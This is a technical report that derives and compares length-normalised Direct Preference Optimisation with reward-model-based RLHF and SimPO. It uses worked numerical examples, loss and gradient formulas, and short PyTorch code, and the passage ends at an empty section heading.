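# Length-normalised Direct Preference Optimisation and how it compares with reward-model-based RLHF

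## Preference training, the KL penalty and the derivation of DPO

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example contains a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Length-normalised DPO divides each response's score by its number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

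*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO as a more direct way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems. Classic RLHF trains a separate network, the reward model, to score responses, and then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. DPO does not use a separate reward model, but both methods start from the same formula, which weighs reward against distance from the model as it was before preference training.

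### How a language model assigns a probability to a response

A token is often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, a language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. GPT-2, which Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained on human judgements in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. To write a response, the computer draws one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end.

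The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response and y₁ to yₙ are its tokens. The policy, π, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

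A response whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has probability 0.1, their product. Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners add logarithms instead, which here gives −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. All logarithms in this report are natural, so the unit is the nat. Each additional token lowers the total or, if its probability is 1, leaves it unchanged. If the token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.5, a 200-token response has a log-probability of about −139 and a 100-token response about −69, regardless of their quality.

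### What supervised fine-tuning leaves undone

A pretrained model continues text the way web pages and books do, so it may not answer a question well. The usual next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write good responses to a set of prompts and training raises the probability of each token they wrote. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and built an SFT dataset of about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

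SFT trains only on examples of what to do. If the model tends to pad its answers or invent citations, the demonstrations don't mark those habits as worse than the alternative. Lambert explains in his course on the subject that SFT often teaches a model to repeat specific token sequences, while preference tuning gives contrastive feedback on the whole response. Leaving out bad examples does have a benefit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that an objective built from good examples alone has an upper bound, which keeps training stable. However, hard problems may offer few good examples to learn from, and the objective favours staying close to the distribution that produced the data.

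Two experiments help show how much the missing information matters. Ouyang's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to an SFT model of the same size in about 73% of comparisons. InstructGPT was trained on comparison data for some 33,000 prompts as well as the demonstrations, so this result mixes the effect of the method with that of more data. Rafailov and colleagues ran a tighter test on summaries of Reddit posts, keeping the preference data fixed. SFT on the preferred responses alone gave no significant improvement over the SFT model they had started from. DPO, which also used the rejected responses, produced summaries that GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred to human-written ones about 61% of the time.

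*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports the same ordering for two newer base models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline. The paper's explanation is that the training set, UltraFeedback, is designed for preference learning, so its preferred responses are better than the alternatives but not necessarily worth copying. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about SFT on carefully written demonstrations.

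Preference tuning is now one of several stages that developers use after pretraining. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement by checking responses with a program, such as a unit test for code. DPO and classic RLHF are both preference-tuning methods, best suited to responses that a person can judge but no program can check.

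### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Both methods learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The labels may come from a person or another language model. Comparisons are more practical to collect than absolute scores, because Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to score consistently, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks. It is also easy to collect many comparisons at once. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking.

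A pair records which response won and not by how much. To recover amounts from wins and losses, both methods rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden number, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

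The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 0.5, a large positive difference gives a value near 1, and a large negative difference gives a value near 0.

In a toy example, a model can answer a prompt in only three ways, A, B and C. Before preference training it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, so the best response is also the least likely. Under the Bradley-Terry model, C beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B beats A with the same probability, and C beats A with probability σ(2) = 0.88. Rewards of 10, 11 and 12 would give the same predictions, because the formula uses only the differences between rewards.

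Disagreement is thus normal under the model. Even when A's reward is two points lower than C's, one judgement in eight favours A. Real judges disagree more often than this; Ouyang's training contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. Two independent judges who each pick the better response with probability p agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the simplifying assumption that every pair was equally hard, 73% agreement corresponds to p of about 0.84 and a reward difference of about 1.6.

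A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden numbers. Its usual starting point is the SFT model, with a new final layer that outputs a single score in place of next-token probabilities. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the preference pairs:

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

This loss is the negative log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the label. The InstructGPT reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the choices of the contractors who had supplied their training data, and 69.6% accurate for other contractors. The contractors disagreed with each other often enough that there was not much room for improvement.

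DPO and RLHF also differ in whether the policy trains offline, on responses collected beforehand, or online, on responses it generates during training. DPO in its basic form is offline. Classic RLHF first collects preference pairs and fits the reward model, then trains the policy online. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm, repeatedly samples new responses from the policy and scores them with the reward model.

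Whether to collect new human labels as the policy changes is a separate choice. Ziegler and colleagues compared training a reward model once with retraining it on judgements of the policy's latest responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with new labels 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style, the two policies did about equally well.

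### Reward minus a penalty for distance

A reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. If training maximises only the reward model's score, the policy can start producing odd text that happens to score well. Classic RLHF therefore penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training.

The charge uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

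KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all responses y of π(y | x) × log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The logarithm on the right is the log-ratio of a response. It is positive if the response is more probable under the policy than under the reference model, and negative if it is less probable. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

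The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. If the policy in the toy case always answers C, its divergence from the reference model is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 nats. The divergence of the reference model from the policy is infinite, because the reference model gives A and B positive probability and the policy gives them none.

With that, the objective that RLHF and DPO share fits on one line:

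maximise over π: (average reward of the policy's responses) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward for each response, giving r(x, y) − β × log-ratio, whose average is the line above. Ouyang and colleagues used the same expression for InstructGPT. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as the standard formulation, often with the SFT model as the reference.

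The KL penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model and preserves variety in the responses. In Ziegler's style experiments it was also part of the task, since the labellers judged only style and the researchers relied on the reference model to keep responses coherent and on topic.

In the toy case at β = 1, a policy identical to the reference model has an average reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so its total is 0.7. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a KL penalty of 1.61, so its total is 0.39. Some policy between these two must have a higher total than either.

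### From the objective to a loss, in four steps

Rafailov and colleagues derive from this objective a loss that needs no reward model or sampling. Lambert's *Lecture 6* goes through the same algebra line by line, in four steps.

**The best policy in closed form.** For a single prompt, the objective is the average over the policy's responses of r − β log(π / π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π / π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

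average of log[π / (π_ref × exp(r/β))]

This resembles a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. It falls short of being one because that expression, summed over all responses, does not come to 1. Dividing the expression by its own sum repairs this. The sum is the partition function, Z(x):

Z(x) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

The quantity to minimise is now a genuine KL divergence minus log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions coincide. So the best policy is the repaired denominator:

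π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In the toy case at β = 1, multiplying the reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by exp(0), exp(1) and exp(2) gives 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing each by Z gives the optimal policy. At β = 5 the multipliers are only 1, 1.22 and 1.49.

| | Reward | Reference model | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
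| Response A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Response B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Response C | 2 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Average reward | | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.83 |
| KL from reference, in nats | | 0 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

At β = 1, the optimal policy has an expected reward of 1.35 and a KL penalty of 0.32, which gives an objective value of 1.03, compared with 0.7 and 0.39 for the two extreme policies. At β = 5, the penalty is so strong that the optimal distribution barely changes from the reference, and the worst response remains the most likely.

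*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior belief, the factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimum is the updated belief. The odds of C against A are 0.4 under the reference model. At β = 1, the evidence multiplies them by exp(2) = 7.39, giving new odds of 2.96. On this reading, the optimum is a reweighted distribution rather than the single best response.

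The formula defines the target policy, but the policy is hard to compute because Z(x) sums over every possible response. For responses of exactly 100 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. RLHF avoids computing the sum by sampling responses and adjusting the policy in small steps, while DPO removes Z(x) from the training objective.

**From the policy back to the reward.** Take logarithms of the closed form and solve for the reward:

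r(x, y) = β × log[π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β × log Z(x)

The optimal policy and the reference model therefore determine the reward, except for a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. The first term on the right, β times the log-ratio, is the implicit reward. At β = 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, and adding β log Z = 1.03 gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At β = 5, the implicit rewards are −0.76, 0.24 and 1.24, with the same gaps between them.

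Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can express any reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. Adding such a constant to all rewards for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Reward functions that differ only by these constants therefore form a family with the same behaviour, and each family contains exactly one member that is β times a log-ratio. The proof requires β to be above zero and the reference model to give every response a nonzero probability. A response with reference probability zero would stay at zero whatever its reward.

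**The cancellation of Z.** The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both carry the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(β × log-ratio of y₁ − β × log-ratio of y₂)

For C against A at β = 1, this gives σ(0.97 + 1.03) = σ(2) = 0.88, as before, without needing to know Z. Z cancels because both answers share a prompt. If a judge compared answers to two different questions, two different partition functions would remain in the formula.

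**The loss.** The log-ratios in the last formula belong to the optimal policy, which nobody has. DPO puts the trainable policy in its place and chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For one pair, the loss is:

−log σ(β × log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] − β × log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)])

The quantity inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. This is the loss for training a reward model, with implicit rewards in place of the network's scores. Computing the loss takes four log-probabilities, those of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model.

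Training starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every log-ratio and margin is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In an example with β = 1, 88% of a large number of labels comparing C with A favour C. At a margin of 2, the loss is 0.13 for a label favouring C and 2.13 for a label favouring A, with an average of 0.37. At a margin of 4, the loss is almost zero for the majority labels but 4.02 for each of the others, and the average rises to 0.50. The minority labels therefore stop the margin from growing past 2, which is the true reward difference.

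Each gradient update raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a strength of β × σ(−margin). The sigmoid factor is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 at a margin of 2, so pairs that the policy already orders correctly have less and less influence as their margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises one probability and lowers the other without this factor. On summarisation, it produced a model that filled its outputs with the word "when".

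### What the equivalence assumes

The policy that minimises the DPO loss is the one that maximises the objective DPO shares with RLHF, if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policy can represent the optimum, and the data are plentiful enough to determine it. Any of these conditions can fail, and the common summary of Rafailov's result, that DPO and RLHF optimise the same thing, omits them.

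The Bradley-Terry model implies that preferences are strictly consistent. If C beats B 73% of the time and B beats A 73% of the time, C must beat A 88% of the time. A judge who weighs accuracy in one comparison and tone in the next may break this rule, and could even prefer A to C. DPO and standard reward models both assume Bradley-Terry preferences, so the failure of that assumption does not by itself favour either method. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that the failure affects the two methods differently. If preferences depart from the Bradley-Terry model by an amount γ, then under the paper's bounds DPO's shortfall grows at least in proportion to γ, and RLHF's grows no faster than γ². RLHF has this advantage only with a large enough reward model; with a small one, the two methods degrade about equally. These rates come from a theoretical model and leave out the constants, so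 they do not show how large the gap is for any real dataset.

The first step of the derivation assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network cannot produce every distribution because its responses share parameters, so updating the parameters for one response also affects others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) uses a small example to show that this limitation can reverse a preference even when the data are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

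Their example has three responses with rewards 2, 3 and 1, and a reference model that gives each a probability of one third. The policy has a single parameter, θ, and assigns probabilities in proportion to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response's probability always lowers that of the second, which is the best response. When comparisons between the first and third responses vastly outnumber all others, DPO fits them by raising θ. In the extreme case at β = 1, θ approaches 1 and the probabilities approach 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The best response loses nearly three quarters of its probability, and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85.

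RLHF with an accurate reward model would move θ in the opposite direction. It would first learn all three rewards, since a separate network can fit them independently, and then find the θ with the best balance of reward and distance from the reference model. Staying at the reference model is always an option, so the optimum cannot have a lower average reward than the reference model has. A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model with billions of parameters, but the number of possible responses exceeds any parameter count by hundreds of orders of magnitude, so the mismatch exists in large models too. The example does not show how large it is there. Gopalan and colleagues also report that a modified loss with extra variables to absorb the mismatch did better than DPO on held-out human preferences, which suggests that the mismatch is not negligible.

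The equivalence needs enough labels per comparison to estimate the reward difference from their frequencies. If the dataset contains only ten comparisons of C with A, there is a 28% chance that all ten favour C. With no labels favouring A to keep the margin at 2, the loss then keeps falling as the policy drives the probability of A towards zero. Real datasets usually have one label for each pair, so they depend on similar pairs elsewhere in the data for opposing labels.

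The comparisons must also connect the responses with one another. Any number of labels comparing only C with A will determine only the ratio of those two probabilities. A policy that gives B 0.90, C about 0.075 and A about 0.025 has the same loss on those labels as the true optimum, although it has moved most of its probability to a response that no judge saw. It is also a problem if the pairs come from another model whose typical responses the policy would seldom write. Rafailov's recipe uses the SFT model that generated the pairs as the reference. If that model is not available, the recipe first makes a substitute by running SFT on the chosen responses.

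Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that equivalence also requires the optimal policy to give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. They prove that this condition fails when the reference model gives the rejected response a high enough probability relative to the chosen one, and conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise different objectives. This happens in the toy case at β = 5. The reference model's log-probability is log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 nats higher for A than for C, while the reward difference divided by β is only 0.4, and the optimum still ranks A first and C last.

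The derivation still holds here. At that optimum the implicit rewards of C and A differ by 1.24 + 0.76 = 2, the true reward difference, so with plentiful Bradley-Terry data the policy that maximises the RLHF objective also minimises the DPO loss. The derivation requires the better response to have the higher log-ratio, but not the higher probability. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF produces a policy with the same wrong ranking, and describe it as the optimal trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model. Their condition is better understood as a test of whether the target DPO and RLHF share is a good one, given the reference model and β.

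Their practical warning is stronger. Updates weaken as the margin grows, so training may stall before the better response becomes more probable than the worse one. In the toy case at β = 5, C and A become equally probable only at a margin of 4.6, where the sigmoid factor is down to 0.01. At β = 0.1, Rafailov's default, they become equally probable at a margin of 0.09, where the factor is still 0.48. Real responses, however, differ by far more than the toy case's 0.92 nats. If the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one 100, with token probabilities averaging 0.5 in both, the gap is 69 nats, and even at β = 0.1 the policy would need a margin of 6.9 to close it. But that gap comes entirely from the chosen response's extra tokens, so a policy that still ranks it lower has not necessarily learned the wrong preference.

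## Dividing by length: the loss for one preference pair

Plain DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for a response from the policy's. This removes much of the effect of length, because both log-probabilities fall in the same way as responses get longer. At the start of training, a 100-token response and a 400-token response therefore both have a log-ratio of zero.

The reference model only partly corrects for length. The log-ratio is also a sum over tokens, so length matters again once the policy changes. If training makes every token in two responses 1% more probable, the log-ratio rises by about 1 for a 100-token response and by about 4 for a 400-token one. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) measured the rank correlation between a response's length and its average token log-probability after training. It was 0.82 for a model trained on whole-response log-probabilities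 without a reference model, 0.59 for a DPO model, and 0.34 for a model trained with SimPO, their own method, which divides by length.

### The loss and its symbols

Length-normalised DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response. For one preference pair, the loss is:

−log σ(β × log[π(chosen | x) / π_ref(chosen | x)] / |chosen| − β × log[π(rejected | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] / |rejected|)

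This loss uses the same symbols as the plain DPO loss, plus |chosen| and |rejected|, the numbers of tokens in the two responses. The implicit reward of a response is now β times its average log-ratio per token. Every pair still starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

The derivation of plain DPO relies on the β log Z(x) terms in the two rewards cancelling. If each reward is divided by the length of its response, these terms become β log Z(x) / |chosen| and β log Z(x) / |rejected|, which cancel only if the lengths are equal. The normalised loss divides only the log-ratios and omits Z(x), so it does not follow from that derivation and needs its own justification.

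### A pair on which the two losses disagree

Suppose that, partway through training, a chosen response of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of +3 and a rejected response of 400 tokens has a log-ratio of +4. Both are now more probable than under the reference model. The average log-ratio per token is 0.03 for the chosen response and 0.01 for the rejected one.

| | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
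| Tokens | 100 | 400 | | |
| Log-ratio | +3 | +4 | | |
| Implicit reward, plain DPO, β = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.744 |
| Implicit reward, normalised DPO, β = 5 | 0.15 | 0.05 | +0.10 | 0.644 |

The policy now favours the rejected response by plain DPO's measure but the chosen response by the normalised measure. The plain DPO loss is therefore higher than at the start of training, and the normalised loss is lower.

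Plain DPO magnifies any steady per-token change in a long response, whether upwards or downwards, so normalising the loss does not inherently favour short responses. If the log-ratios were −3 and −4 instead, plain DPO would give a margin of +0.10 and the normalised form a margin of −0.10, because the 400-token response would have lost more log-probability in total but less per token.

### What the division corrects

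The choice between the two measures depends on what the extra tokens mean. The simplest argument for dividing by length concerns datasets in which the chosen responses tend to be longer. Suppose that the 400-token response is the chosen one, the 100-token response is the rejected one, and training makes every token in both 1% more probable. The policy has learned nothing about which response is better, yet plain DPO at β = 0.1 gives a margin of 0.3 and a lower loss, while the normalised margin is zero. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) also cite the bias towards length in human and model preferences to justify the division in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

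Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, tries to derive a loss from this bias. Malladi assumes that a language model acting as judge scores a response by its length times its quality per token, and that training should recover the quality per token. A 400-token response with a quality of 0.01 per token would then score 4 and usually beat a 100-token response with a quality of 0.02, which scores 2. Malladi equates quality per token with the policy's average log-probability and gets a length-normalised loss without a reference model.

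Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy and acknowledges working backwards from the result. Dividing by length stops a response from gaining an advantage through its number of tokens, but it does not correct labels that the judge got wrong. The judge in the example still tends to pick the long response, and the normalised loss still trains the policy to give that response the higher per-token average.

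The infinity in Malladi's title refers to a related problem in the derivation of plain DPO, where the sum that defines Z(x) may be infinite if reward grows with length. For example, with a reward of 0.01 per token and β = 0.1, each extra token multiplies exp(r/β) by about 1.105. If the reference model has the same chance of stopping after every token, the sum is finite only if its responses average fewer than about 10.5 tokens. A cap on response length makes the sum finite for any reference model, but if the model tends to write longer responses than this, the longest ones dominate the sum.

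In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) justify dividing by response length on the grounds that the variance of the log-ratio grows with it. If the log-ratios of individual tokens vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their total has a standard deviation of 1 at 100 tokens and 2 at 400. Dividing by length overcorrects, since the averages then have standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.005. Dividing by the square root of the length would make the two equal. Dividing by the full length is exactly right when the log-ratio of every token shifts by the same amount, and real log-ratios probably combine a steady shift with independent variation.

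Dividing by length also has a drawback when two responses differ in only a few tokens, because each token affects the reward less as the response gets longer. Meng and colleagues mention mathematics pairs in which changing a single token, such as the answer to 2 + 2, flips the label. If the policy lowers the log-probability of one wrong token by 4 and leaves the others alone, the plain implicit reward at β = 0.1 falls by 0.4 whatever the response's length. The normalised reward at β = 5 falls by 0.2 in a 100-token response and by 0.05 in a 400-token one.

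### The code, and which tokens count

Rafailov and colleagues give their loss as a short function in PyTorch, a Python library for training neural networks. The version below adds division by length and a helper function that computes a response's log-probability and counts its tokens.

```python
import torch.nn.functional as F

def response_logprob(logits, tokens, mask):
    # logits: (batch, length, vocabulary); tokens, mask: (batch, length)
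    # mask is 1 on response tokens and the end token,
    # and 0 on the prompt and padding
    logps = logits[:, :-1].log_softmax(-1)   # position t predicts token t+1
    logps = logps.gather(-1, tokens[:, 1:, None]).squeeze(-1)
    mask = mask[:, 1:]
    return (logps * mask).sum(-1), mask.sum(-1)

def length_normalised_dpo_loss(pi_c, ref_c, n_c, pi_r, ref_r, n_r, beta):
    reward_c = beta * (pi_c - ref_c) / n_c   # chosen
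    reward_r = beta * (pi_r - ref_r) / n_r   # rejected
    return -F.logsigmoid(reward_c - reward_r).mean()
```

The training program calls the helper four times for each batch, on the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. Only the two calls under the policy need gradients. Deleting `/ n_c` and `/ n_r` gives plain DPO.

The mask selects the tokens that enter both the sum and the count. It excludes prompt tokens because the loss concerns the probability of a response given its prompt. It also excludes padding, the filler that brings all sequences in a batch to the same length, because padding is not part of the response. It includes the token that ends the response because the policy has to predict that token like any other, and without it the loss would contain no direct signal about when to stop. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference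 Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) defines the count the same way, as the tokens whose log-probabilities contribute to the log-ratio, including any end-of-turn token that the model scores.

Miscounting tokens can change the result without causing an error message. If the program pads both responses in the example to 400 tokens and divides by the padded length, the margin at β = 5 becomes 5 × (3 − 4) / 400, or −0.0125. Because the divisor is the same for both responses, the loss is plain DPO with a very small β. If the program instead counts a 200-token prompt as part of each response, the margin shrinks from 0.10 to about 0.017.

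### The gradient

Let m be the margin. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −σ(−m). The error term σ(−m), which also appears in plain DPO's gradient, is the probability of the opposite label under the current implicit rewards.

The reference model is frozen, so its log-probabilities are constants and only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the derivative of m. Each of these is a sum over tokens. Writing ∇ for the derivative with respect to the policy's parameters, the gradient of the loss for one pair is:

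−σ(−m) × [β/|chosen| × (sum of ∇ log π over the chosen tokens) − β/|rejected| × (sum of ∇ log π over the rejected tokens)]

For plain DPO the formula is the same, with β in place of β/|chosen| and β/|rejected|. Plain DPO therefore gives every token in both responses a weight of β times the error term, while the normalised loss gives each token β/|y| times the error term, where |y| is the length of the response that contains it. For the worked pair, the weights are:

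| | Plain DPO, β = 0.1 | Normalised DPO, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error term | 0.525 | 0.475 |
| Weight of each chosen token | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| Weight of each rejected token | 0.053 | 0.006 |
| Total over 100 chosen tokens | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Total over 400 rejected tokens | 21.0 | 2.4 |

With a weight of 0.024, raising the log-probability of one chosen token by 0.1 lowers the loss by about 0.0024. The error terms of the two methods are almost equal here, so nearly all the difference between the weights comes from β and the division by length.

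Under plain DPO, the rejected response has four times the total weight of the chosen one because it has four times as many tokens. Under the normalised loss, the totals are equal. Normalisation also stops a pair of long responses from outweighing a pair of short ones in the same batch. According to Meng and colleagues, this imbalance can let long responses dominate DPO training.

Total weight is only a rough guide to influence, because the gradients of different tokens may point in different directions and partly cancel. If they were all of similar size and unrelated, the sum over the rejected response's 400 tokens would be only twice as large as the sum over the chosen response's 100. The rejected response would then have about twice the influence of the chosen one under plain DPO, and about half under the normalised loss. Which method comes closer to equal influence depends on how closely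 token gradients align in a real model.

### Converting β between the two scales

If both responses in a pair have L tokens, dividing each log-ratio by L has the same effect as dividing β by L, so normalised DPO at β gives the same loss as plain DPO at β/L. At 300 tokens, a normalised β of 5 is equivalent to a plain β of about 0.017. Rafailov's default of 0.1 is equivalent to a normalised β of 30 at that length, so a normalised β of 5 penalises departure from the reference model less than the plain default does, even though 5 is 50 times larger than 0.1.

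When the two responses differ in length, no single β in plain DPO is equivalent to the normalised β. In the worked pair, the normalised β of 5 acts like a plain β of 0.05 on the chosen response and 0.0125 on the rejected one.

Researchers search larger values of β for the normalised loss to account for the change of scale. Ahrabian and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 0.5 for plain DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for the normalised form. In a theoretical comparison, Khorasani and colleagues set the normalised β to the plain β times the mean response length, which matches the two scales at that length. By this rule, a plain β of 0.05 becomes 18.2 if responses average 364 tokens. They warn that matching the scales numerically does not imply equal KL regularisation. A normalised β of 18.2 acts like a plain β of 0.18 on a 100-token response and 0.018 on a 1,000-token one, so the match holds only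 near the average length.

The comparison by Khorasani and colleagues also shows how variation in length can be mistaken for noise in the preferences. It uses two prompts with the same mean response length, and every pair has the same difference in average log-ratio, but lengths vary more for one prompt than for the other. They fit a scale for each prompt, which acts much like a temperature in their method. The prompt with more variable lengths gets a larger scale when they use whole-response log-ratios, as if its preferences were less certain, but the two scales are equal when they use length-normalised log-ratios. The example is artificial, and they do not claim that length normalisation guarantees better responses.

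It is easy to switch to the length-normalised loss and forget to raise β. The *DPO Trainer* documentation for Hugging Face's widely used training library lists a length-normalised loss, `sigmoid_norm`, and a default β of 0.1, with no separate default for this loss. For 300-token responses, a β of 0.1 in the normalised loss acts like a β of about 0.0003 in the plain loss. To reach a margin of 2, the average log-ratios of the two responses would have to differ by 20 nats per token at β = 0.1, compared with 0.4 at β = 5.

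The error term would then stay near 0.5 for almost every pair, however well the policy had learned to separate the responses. The loss would remain close to 0.69, and pairs that the policy already orders correctly would keep nearly their full weight. A small β would not shrink the updates much either, because the library's default optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size and so largely cancels a constant factor.

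The documentation defines the logged implicit rewards as β times the full log-ratio, without dividing by length. If the library also applies this definition to the normalised loss, then at β = 5 it will log the worked pair with a reward of 15 for the chosen response and 20 for the rejected one. It will then report a margin of −5 and count the pair as wrongly ordered, even though the margin inside the loss is +0.10.

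### SimPO as the same loss with a different margin

SimPO, short for Simple Preference Optimization, also averages over tokens but has no reference model. Its implicit reward is β times the policy's average log-probability per token, and it subtracts a constant γ, the target margin, from the difference between the two rewards. Writing avg log π(y) for the log-probability of response y divided by its number of tokens, the SimPO loss for one pair is:

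−log σ(β × [avg log π(chosen) − avg log π(rejected)] − γ)

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO's reward to match how a trained model generates responses. The reference model isn't used in generation, so a response can have a high log-ratio and still be improbable. In almost half of the training pairs that their DPO model ordered correctly by implicit reward, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one. SimPO uses the average log-probability as the reward, so the two orderings cannot differ. Leaving out the reference model also saves memory and computation.

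The normalised DPO margin turns into SimPO's after one rearrangement. The logarithm of a quotient is a difference of logarithms, so each average log-ratio equals avg log π(y) minus avg log π_ref(y). Grouping the policy's terms and the reference model's terms gives:

margin = β × [avg log π(chosen) − avg log π(rejected)] − γ_pair

γ_pair = β × [avg log π_ref(chosen) − avg log π_ref(rejected)]

Length-normalised DPO is therefore SimPO with the constant γ replaced by a value, γ_pair, that depends on the reference model and differs between pairs. If the reference model gives the chosen response an average log-probability of −0.8 and the rejected one −1.0, then γ_pair is 1.0 at β = 5. If the reference model gave every token the same probability, γ_pair would be zero for every pair, and the loss would be the SimPO loss without a target margin.

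Meng and colleagues apply the same rearrangement to plain DPO, where the margin from the reference model is β times the difference between whole-response log-probabilities. For responses of 100 and 400 tokens with the averages above, those log-probabilities are −80 and −400. The margin at β = 0.1 is therefore 32, mostly because the responses differ in length.

Ahrabian and colleagues point out the link between normalised DPO and SimPO, but their printed equation for the per-pair margin divides the reference model's probability by the number of tokens before taking the logarithm instead of after, and it leaves out β. For the example, the printed equation gives about 321 and the correct one gives 1.0. Both errors are only in the explanation, since the paper's training objective is correct.

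The choice of margin affects which pairs have the most weight early in training. Suppose β = 5 and the reference model favours the chosen response by 0.2 nats per token in one pair and the rejected response by the same amount in another. Normalised DPO starts both pairs at a margin of 0, with an error term of 0.5. SimPO with γ = 1 starts the first pair at the same margin and error term, but it starts the second at a margin of −2, with an error term of 0.88.

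Ahrabian and colleagues argue that the per-pair margin may make normalised DPO less prone to overfitting and less sensitive to wrong labels, because it puts less emphasis than SimPO on pairs that are hard for the reference model. The example supports this if the reference model favours the rejected response because the label is wrong. If the label is right and the reference model is wrong, SimPO gives more weight to a pair on which the model needs correcting. Ahrabian and colleagues acknowledge that their argument therefore depends on whether the labels or the reference model is more reliable.

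### Where the method came from

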